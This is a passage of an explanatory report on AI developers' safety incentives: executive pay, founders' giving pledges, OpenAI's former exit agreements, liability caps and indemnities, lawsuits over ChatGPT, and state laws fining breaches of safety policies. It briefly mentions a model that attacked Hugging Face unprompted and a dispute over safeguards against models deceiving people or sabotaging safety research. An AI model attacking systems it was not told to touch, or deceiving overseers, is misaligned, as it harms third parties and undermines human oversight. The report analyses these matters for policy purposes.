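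Transocean used two measures, one for the rate of recorded injuries and one for how severe incidents could have been. Companies usually express the injury rate as the number of cases per 200,000 hours of work. Transocean had about 18,000 employees. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, the nine deaths added

9 × 200,000 ÷ 36,000,000 = 0.05

to the rate, exactly as much as nine cuts that needed stitches. A fall in minor injuries elsewhere could easily hide a disaster. The company had shown better judgment a year earlier, when it withheld all executive bonuses after four deaths. Following public anger over the 2010 payments, its top executives gave the safety portion, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

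Boeing's directors also changed pay after disasters. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Two months later Boeing announced that it would base 60 percent of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business on safety and quality. Previously, 75 percent had depended on financial results.

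This is a much heavier weight than Microsoft gives to security, and it applies to thousands of managers and other staff. Its effect is hard to judge, however, because the Federal Aviation Administration also limited production of the 737 MAX and sent more inspectors to the factories. Either step could improve quality without any change in pay.

Research on ordinary workers looks more encouraging. *The Use of Incentives/Feedback to Enhance Work Place Safety* (McAfee and Winn, 1989) reviewed studies of rewards and feedback, all of which reported safer behavior or fewer accidents, at least in the short term. Many of the programs studied rewarded specific acts that a supervisor could see, such as wearing protective equipment.

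Rewards for low injury counts are more doubtful, because workers can earn them by not reporting injuries. *Under-reporting of Work-related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed workers and found that fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30 percent had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. One barrier to reporting was managers' wish to reach a goal of no reported injuries. But a 2012 GAO review found only two studies that tested whether incentive programs themselves reduced reporting, and neither found a link. Experts and industry officials still told GAO that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting.

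Even an honest count of small accidents is of little use in predicting large ones. In *Risky Rewards* (2015), a study of bonuses in hazardous industries, Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argued that companies concentrate on injury rates and neglect the risk of a major disaster. A drilling company can reduce falls and finger injuries without making a blowout less likely.

An AI developer that paid bonuses for having few security incidents would have both problems. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity during the tests that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. If their bonuses had depended on a low count, they would have had a reason to explain it away. It would be safer to reward work that outsiders can check, such as giving an evaluator full access before release or fixing the faults the evaluator finds, and to cancel deferred pay if someone concealed a failure.

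### What other developers disclose

The pay of other AI companies' leaders includes little that resembles even Microsoft's modest arrangement. Dario Amodei received $18 million in 2025 and his sister Daniela $16.4 million, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Their salaries doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026. Some of the stock units Anthropic granted them in 2026 depend on their staying at the company and some on its stock market listing, but neither condition concerns safety.

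The grants are small compared with the roughly 240 million shares each founder already owns. A half-cent rise in the share price would add about $1.2 million to a founder's wealth, more than a security bonus of $1.1 million like the one estimated for Nadella.

Stock that employees receive only if they stay also makes resigning more expensive. The units granted to each Amodei in 2026 were worth about $244 million at the offering price of $83 a share, based on the share counts in Gerut's *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026), but that was only around 1 percent of the value of their existing shares. Unearned stock may be a much larger part of an ordinary employee's wealth. Such awards discourage resignations, which were the main penalty OpenAI suffered for breaking its promise of computing power.

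The directors who set executives' pay at Anthropic also have money in the company. An article by 张, *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*, reports that Vas Narasimhan, who chairs the compensation committee, bought about $10 million of Anthropic's stock soon after joining the board. The Trust elected him, but the rule against owning shares applies to its trustees, not to the directors they choose. The committee's other member, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds have invested $777 million in Anthropic. Both directors would lose money in a disaster, but they would also gain from a profitable release that put mainly outsiders at risk.

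SpaceX, which owns xAI, has tied Elon Musk's pay to several goals, but none of the reported ones concerns AI safety. Gerut describes two awards totaling 1.3 billion shares. Both depend on the company's market value, and one also requires a human colony on Mars, while the other requires data centers in space. Meeting every goal could bring Musk $650 billion to $700 billion.

At Alphabet, Sundar Pichai received $10.9 million in 2025, of which $8.8 million paid for his personal security. Changes in the value of his unearned shares brought his pay to $213.9 million by another official measure, KSL reports. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has long taken a salary of $1 and no bonus, so his income from the company depends on his shares. Neither Alphabet nor Meta has announced that these leaders' pay depends on any measure of AI safety.

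OpenAI is still private and discloses much less. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and the nonprofit's tax return for that year put his pay at about $76,000. If he still has no equity, the company could claw back almost nothing from him. Greg Brockman's stake of about $30 billion gives him a much stronger financial interest in the company's growth. OpenAI will have to describe its executives' pay when it publishes the registration statement for its own listing.

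### The founders' giving pledges

Anthropic's seven cofounders have each pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei explained the pledges as a response to the danger that AI will concentrate wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also been struggling with the question of what could happen if its staff become extremely rich.

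A founder with 240 million shares owned about $20 billion of stock at the offering price and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80 percent. If a risky release then raised the share price by 10 percent, she would gain $400 million instead of $2 billion. Her conscience, or her fear of a disaster, should more easily outweigh the smaller sum, since another $400 million would matter little to most people who already have $4 billion.

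However, the pledge reduces her losses in the same proportion. If releasing a model is worth more to her on average than waiting, it is still worth more when she keeps only a fifth of the proceeds either way. She might also care as much about the charities as about her own fortune, in which case the pledge would hardly weaken her motive to raise the share price, because a higher price would give the charities more to spend.

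Anthropic's other giving has the same feature. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), its board may give the company's Public Benefit Fund another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a program in which the company donates up to three shares for each one they pledge to charity. An employee who thinks a release is too risky may therefore have to weigh that risk against the good the donated shares could do.

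Nobody can enforce the founders' pledges. Anthropic's registration statement calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the dates, amounts and recipients open. A founder who changed her mind would lose only her reputation for generosity. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away up to 98 percent of her shares and keep her say in the founders' controlling vote. Donors can sometimes keep the votes on the shares they give away, too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

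Outsiders will at least be able to follow some of the giving. American securities rules require a listed company's directors and executive officers to report gifts of stock within two business days, and these rules cover Dario and Daniela Amodei. Shares given to a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor recommend grants later, would be reported as a gift right away, but the money might not reach a working charity for years.

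No published term of the pledges depends on safety. A founder could add one by placing the shares she plans to keep in an escrow account, to go to a named charity if Anthropic released a model that had failed an outside test. She would have $4 billion of her own at stake, so this would affect her far more directly than a penalty on the company. But she could also lose the shares because the other founders approved a release over her objection, so the agreement would have to exempt a founder who had opposed the release in writing.

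For now, the founders are restrained more firmly by the agreement with the banks that sold Anthropic's shares than by their pledges. The agreement bars them from selling some of their shares for up to 365 days after November 18, 2026. It is meant to steady the share price, but it also works like a short deferral of pay, because a disaster in the first year would reduce the value of shares they could not yet sell. The Amodeis had already sold some stock in April at $25.91 a share.

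### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of an AI company tying people's pay to their conduct worked against safety. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Kelsey Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits they had already earned.

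Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, expecting to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. Former staff were among the few people who could have told the public whether OpenAI was keeping its safety promises, such as the one about computing power. The agreements therefore made outsiders less likely to learn of a breach.

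Altman responded within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, but the company's leaders were still responsible for the terms.

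Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where both sides had made such a promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking developers to stop forbidding criticism over safety. OpenAI could abandon the threat so quickly because it both enforced the threat and benefited from it, and needed nobody else's consent.

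Anthropic had used similar promises on a smaller scale. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had forbidden former staff to disparage the company. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI never had to cancel anyone's equity for the threat to work, because departing employees could not be sure that the company wouldn't do it. A clawback meant to protect safety would have the same force, and managers could use it against critics in the same way. To prevent this, a developer could let an outside panel decide when an executive forfeits pay, limit forfeiture to breaches listed in the contract, and state that reporting a danger never counts as a breach.

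## What liability have developers accepted?

Someone harmed by an AI product can sue the developer without its consent, whereas a company's own directors decide whether to cancel an executive's bonus. Courts and legislatures impose most liability, but a developer can also accept it voluntarily in a contract. The developer can use the same contract to limit what its customers could otherwise claim.

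Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the injured person must show what a careful developer would have done differently. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. A contractual cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.

### Copyright indemnities

Developers have voluntarily accepted the most liability for copyright claims. In 2023 many businesses hesitated to use generative AI because a copyright owner might sue them if a model reproduced a protected work. Microsoft announced on September 7 that it would protect paying customers of its Copilot products, according to Mondaq. It later extended the promise to customers using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and said it would defend them and pay any adverse judgments. Google and OpenAI made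 similar promises that autumn, and Anthropic followed near the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

*Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) described two indemnities that Google was offering. One covers claims that Google infringed copyright by training its models on protected works, and the other covers claims about what the models produce. Anthropic's indemnity also covers both kinds of claim.

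Suppose an advertising agency publishes a slogan that a model wrote, and a songwriter sues the agency for $5 million. If the indemnity applies, the developer hires the lawyers and pays the judgment. If the developer refuses, the agency can enforce the indemnity in arbitration or court. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exempt this obligation from the usual cap on damages. OpenAI also exempted its indemnity from any cap in the May 2025 version of its business agreement.

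The conditions leave the customer with a good deal of the risk. Microsoft sets five:

- The customer has not disabled or evaded the product's filters and other safety systems.
- It does not use the output in a way it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights.
- It has the right to use the material it put into the product.
- The claim does not concern trademarks.
- If the customer can configure the safety systems, it has implemented all the safeguards Microsoft requires.

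The other companies have similar exclusions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also withdraw the indemnity if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such changes or combinations. These exclusions could matter a lot, because few businesses publish a model's draft without editing it. If the agency's copywriter had changed three words of the slogan, OpenAI could argue that the indemnity no longer applied, while Anthropic would have to show that the songwriter's claim arose from those changes.

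Free users generally get no protection. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* shows that Google requires the customer to have paid for the service, and Google Cloud lists the covered services. OpenAI promises the output indemnity to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and of its API, which lets other software use its models. OpenAI excludes beta products, and Microsoft excludes its early previews.

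Developers differ in how easily they can withdraw the promise. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI cannot materially reduce a customer's protection without that customer's written consent. This is one of the few promises that a developer has almost no way to withdraw, and it protects paying customers who have their own lawyers. Microsoft keeps the same terms for the length of a subscription, but its customers have to follow changes across several documents. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reported that Microsoft had silently removed a paragraph about the indemnity from its terms for Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. The indemnity itself continued under a separate page of requirements.

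No payout under any of these indemnities is publicly known. Anthropic's copyright settlement concerned its own use of pirated books, not a claim against a customer. The indemnities may still have reassured buyers, as the developers wanted. Suggs and Venables wrote that many customers had asked Google for explicit assurance about training data. The indemnities served much the same commercial purpose as the hostages in Williamson's model.

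### Caps on other harm

The same companies accept very little liability when their products cause other kinds of harm. The terms below apply in the United States.

| Terms | Claims that output infringes copyright | Most other claims by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Covered, with no cap | Up to 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| OpenAI, individuals | Not covered | Up to $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
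| Anthropic, business | Covered, with no cap | Up to 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, individuals | Not covered | Up to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Google, general terms | Covered only for paid use of listed services | Up to $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |

A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI under its *Terms of Use* (2026), $120 from Anthropic under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and $240 from Google. OpenAI's users also agree that they rely on its output at their "sole risk." Unless they opt out within 30 days, they must take most disputes to arbitration, and they give up the right to join a class action.

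Business customers are in a similar position. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $1 million a year, and a faulty AI agent destroys records that would cost $50 million to replace. Anthropic's liability cap limits the customer's claim to $1 million, even for negligence or strict liability. If the same customer lost a $50 million copyright case that the indemnity covered, Anthropic would owe the full $50 million.

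Microsoft's terms go further for dangerous uses, which they define as those where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or cause physical or environmental damage. If a hospital built a dosing system on Microsoft's cloud and an injured patient sued Microsoft, the hospital would have to pay Microsoft's damages and legal fees, without limit, even if the patient claimed that Microsoft had designed the service negligently.

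Developers have some reason to treat copyright differently. They choose the training data and design the filters, whereas a customer such as a hospital knows its patients and can check a dose before giving it. But developers also know far more than their customers about how their models fail, and customers can do little about defects they don't know about. Bargaining power probably also explains part of the difference. Large businesses could refuse to buy without a copyright indemnity, while individuals can only accept the standard terms or stop using the product.

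Courts may refuse to enforce a liability cap, particularly after gross negligence or intentional harm, and a contract does not ordinarily bind people who never agreed to it. For example, a cap in OpenAI's contracts with its subscribers could not settle what it might owe Hugging Face for the July 2026 attack. Disclaimers can still help a developer in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot could make things up.

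### When carmakers take responsibility

Some carmakers have accepted responsibility for physical harm. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, years before Volvo had such a car to sell. Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise in 2022 for Drive Pilot, a system it was about to sell.

Drive Pilot had Level 3 automation. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver can look away, but must take over when alerted. S&P Global (2026) treats the manufacturer as liable at Level 3 and above, and gives this as the reason many carmakers offer advanced systems that stay just below Level 3. Mercedes's acceptance of liability was therefore partly a choice to sell a product for which the law might have held it responsible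 anyway.

In the United States, drivers could use Mercedes's system only in heavy traffic, in daylight, and on particular freeways in California and Nevada (Fortune, 2024). Its top speed was 40 miles per hour, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. Crashes at that speed on a congested freeway are rarely fatal, so Mercedes was accepting a risk it could estimate. By April 2024, California's records showed only one sale.

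Mercedes paused the program in January 2026, leaving American buyers with no system of the kind (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). WardsAuto reported that the new S-Class would have a supervised system in the United States while Mercedes worked on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour. Jacobs attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers (*Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). No reported reason involves crash claims, so the pause is not evidence that liability was too expensive. But a company can end this kind of commitment by withdrawing the product, which protects the public as well as keeping the promise would.

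AI developers' terms resemble those for Level 2 driving systems. Anthropic makes business customers responsible for deciding when a person should review the model's output, and OpenAI requires users to supervise its agents and take responsibility for what the agents do. These terms become harder to justify as agents work for longer without anyone watching. Like Mercedes, a developer could accept liability for a narrow task, such as paying invoices under $10,000 from approved suppliers, and then widen the conditions as it learned how often the agent failed.

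### Positions on liability bills

Legislators can impose the liability that developers' contracts exclude. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, was not the right framework for generative AI. He called for a new approach but did not say how much liability it should include.

California's SB 1047 forced developers to be more specific. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that didn't.

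In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to change the bill so that the state would punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so companies should be free to experiment and bear the consequences. Legislators adopted several of these ideas. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

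OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Meta objected that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, if they were liable for what others did with them. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill, arguing that governments regulate other products that may endanger the public. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

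In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would have reduced its liability. Wired reported in April 2026 that under SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. This protection would apply only if the developer had published the required safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. An OpenAI representative testified for the bill, and the company said the bill addressed the most serious risks while helping to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should come with accountability and should not excuse companies from liability.

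A developer that carelessly overlooked a fault in its biological weapons test would be negligent, but a court might not find it reckless, meaning that it had consciously ignored a serious danger. Under SB 3444, the victims would then recover nothing from it. Anthropic opposed the bill but has its own $100 cap on liability. That cap applies to people who accepted its terms, whereas the bill would have applied to everyone. Illinois instead enacted another bill, SB 315, in July.

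The federal SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Congress has not passed, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 review of AI bills. This could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which had no contract with the developer and which nobody had told the model to attack. Other parts of the draft would place government evaluators inside companies, and Anthropic's 2024 objection to detailed rules before any harm has occurred would apply to those parts.

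### Have lawsuits made ChatGPT safer?

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They asked for damages and a court order requiring age checks and parental controls. OpenAI denied causing his death. In its answer that November, it argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safety measures, and cited the clause that says users rely on output at their sole risk.

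OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times around then. The dates help to separate changes the lawsuit could have caused from those it could not.

| Date | OpenAI's change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdraws an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering | Users complained; the Raines had not yet sued |
| August 4, 2025 | Adds reminders to take breaks and promises to detect distress better | Press reports of delusional users; the Raines had not yet sued |
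| August 26, 2025 | Says it will introduce parental controls | The suit became public the same day |
| September 29, 2025 | Launches parental controls | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing earlier that month |
| January 2026 | Begins estimating users' ages to protect minors | Seven more suits in November; new state laws; a plan announced in September |
| February 2026 | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI said few people still chose it |

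The parental controls are the best evidence that a lawsuit changed the product. The Raines had asked for them, OpenAI promised them on the day the suit became public, and they arrived within five weeks. OpenAI wrote in August that it was saying more about its safeguards then because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. But engineers could hardly have planned the whole feature in one day, and the publicity might have produced the same promise without any claim for damages. The suit probably had more effect on the timing of the controls than on the decision to build them.

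Some of the caution was temporary. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns and could now safely relax most of those restrictions for adults. A company that responds mainly to publicity may loosen its safeguards when the publicity fades, but a pending lawsuit gives it a reason to keep records and explain its choices.

Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play characters, gave up more. A mother in Florida sued it in October 2024 after her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. That November the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, its main attraction for them. It also faced regulators' questions and a proposed federal ban, so the suit was not the only cause. Still, removing part of a product under legal pressure is better evidence of deterrence than adding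 a warning.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections." The suits did not cause any of the changes in the table, which all came earlier, although an investigation can influence a company long before officials file a complaint.

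If a court agrees with the states that OpenAI misled the public about safety, a statement that had seemed non-binding will have cost the company money. The attorneys general never accepted ChatGPT's terms, so the $100 cap does not limit what they can seek. However, a company that can be sued over a specific safety claim may decide to make only vague ones.

### Making small accidents expensive

The lawsuits over ChatGPT concern harms that a large company can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to extend liability to much larger risks. Courts cannot collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system, so Weil would have them add punitive damages in smaller cases, where the developer caused harm it can pay for but risked something far worse. He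 would allow this even if the developer had not acted with malice, which courts usually require for punitive damages.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A release has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $20 million, and a separate one-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage that nobody could collect. The expected uncollectible damage is $100 million. To make the developer bear it, courts would have to add punitive damages of

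$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

whenever the smaller accident happened. The developer's expected bill would rise from $2 million to $102 million. If releasing the model without further testing would earn it $50 million, it would now do better to test first.

Weil's proposal has the advantage that regulators would not need to know which precautions work. Developers would look for effective ones, because each precaution that made an accident less likely would save them money. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable for some especially dangerous work, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would require insurance so that there was money to collect.

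American constitutional law restricts such large awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. If the punitive award were nine times the compensation, the developer would owe $200 million in total after an accident, or $20 million on average after allowing for the chance that no accident happens, so it would release the model without testing. A legislature could strengthen the case for larger awards by authorizing them in advance, but the Supreme Court might still strike them down.

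The calculation also depends on how often small accidents precede large ones. If the smaller accident had a chance of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which might itself bankrupt the developer. For the damages to deter the larger harm, both harms must have a common cause. Punishing a developer for a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, would give it little reason to protect its models from theft. Weil accepts that punitive damages should depend on this connection, but a jury would have to judge both the connection and the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

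Liability of this kind could work well against dangers that cause smaller harms first, such as AI agents that break into one company's systems before they can disable a power grid. But if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, nobody will have had a smaller case to bring. This objection also applies to Anthropic's 2024 preference for punishing companies mainly after harm, and it is the best argument for letting someone stop a release beforehand.

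## Can a developer be fined for breaking its own safety policy?

Some laws now allow a developer to be fined for breaking a safety promise, even when nobody was hurt and so nobody can claim damages. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer for departing from its own published safety policy. New York's attorney general will gain the same power in 2027, and Illinois's in 2028. The European Union can impose far larger fines, but for breaching its AI Act, not for breaking a company's policy in itself. As of December 6, 2026, no developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under any of these laws.

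### How a company's policy becomes binding

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the requirement applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The policy must cover ten subjects, including the abilities the company treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of using its models internally. The law lets each company set its own danger thresholds and decide which safeguards are good enough.

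Suppose a developer's policy promises that an outside laboratory will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before release. SB 53 does not require such a test. But once the promise is in the policy, the state attorney general can seek a fine if the developer skips the test, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their own policies, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may not punish employees who manage these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, or use contracts to stop them from reporting one. These protections make a breach more likely to be discovered, since outsiders can seldom tell whether a company ran all the tests it promised.

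New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this wording. It requires a policy that describes the company's methods "in detail," and it gives private citizens no right to sue. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

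### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks regardless of their own policies. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one accepted way to do this. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to write a safety framework, carry it out, and send each revised version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

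A signatory that departs from its framework does not automatically owe a fine, but it loses its easiest way to show that it obeyed the Act. The Commission must also take the signatory's commitments under the code into account when setting any fine. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance another way. The Commission can restrict the sale of a model as well as fine its developer, whereas SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for fines.

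| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, for policies and audits | August 2, 2026, for fines |
| Is departing from the company's own policy a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
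| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Notice of a changed policy | Published with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Sent to the AI Office within five business days, if the company signed the code |

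The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the fines from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Eight minutes of sales

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, Mowshowitz reported. The quarter lasted 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company took in

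$16.8 billion ÷ 132,480 = about $126,800 a minute

A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of sales, and a $3 million fine about 24 minutes. At the same rate, a year's revenue would be $67.2 billion. Three percent of that is about $2 billion, or 11 days of sales. An actual EU fine would probably be smaller, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third.

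Suppose again that breaking a promise would earn a developer $500 million and that California's attorney general has an 80 percent chance of winning. The attorney general would have to prove 625 violations, each at the maximum fine, for the expected penalty to equal the gain. SB 53 does not say how to count violations. If a court counted each day of a continuing breach as one violation, the breach would have to last more than 20 months to reach 625. A single $2 billion fine would deter the same release if the chance of enforcement were above 25 percent.

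Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York also lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But even a $30 million fine would be less than Anthropic's sales in four hours.

Low fines have one advantage when companies write their own rules, because a developer facing a $2 billion fine for breaking its policy could avoid it by promising very little. This is less of a problem for large fines in the EU, where a developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework still has a legal duty to reduce the risk. In the American states, the same penalty applies to weak and strong policies, and a company with a strong policy has more promises to break.

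### Changing the policy first

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can usually remove it. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its policy must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York has the same rule, and so does Illinois (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). None of the three laws requires notice before the change takes effect, sets a standard for the justification, or lets the attorney general reject it.

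A developer might therefore delete its promise of an outside test on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the change on March 31. But the attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the old version while it was still on its website. The company must also publish a report when it releases the model, summarizing the tests it ran under its policy and any part outside evaluators played in them. Hiding the change in that report could amount to a misleading statement.

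A more careful developer would avoid any fine, however large the maximum, by publishing the new policy the day before releasing the model. The justification is still useful because it gives employees and journalists a dated explanation to challenge, and because the company might break the law by giving an explanation it knew was false.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law had given it no new reason to keep that promise. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer with two such documents can keep its ambitious promises out of the enforceable one. It is uncertain whether California could fine a company for departing from the voluntary document.

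Illinois's auditors will make it harder for a developer to hide a departure from its safety policy. But they check whether the developer meets the law's requirements for that policy, and a developer with a weak policy could pass every audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the means to check their claims, and says California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Its writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic.

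Governments can also weaken a developer's safety promise. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under SB 53 depends on how one reads OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the allegation,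 as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work this way, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for working alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

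OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company's case would be stronger if it had clarified the framework before it needed to rely on that reading. Reinterpreting a promise is even easier than amending it, because a company that says its policy has not changed does not have to publish a new version or a justification.

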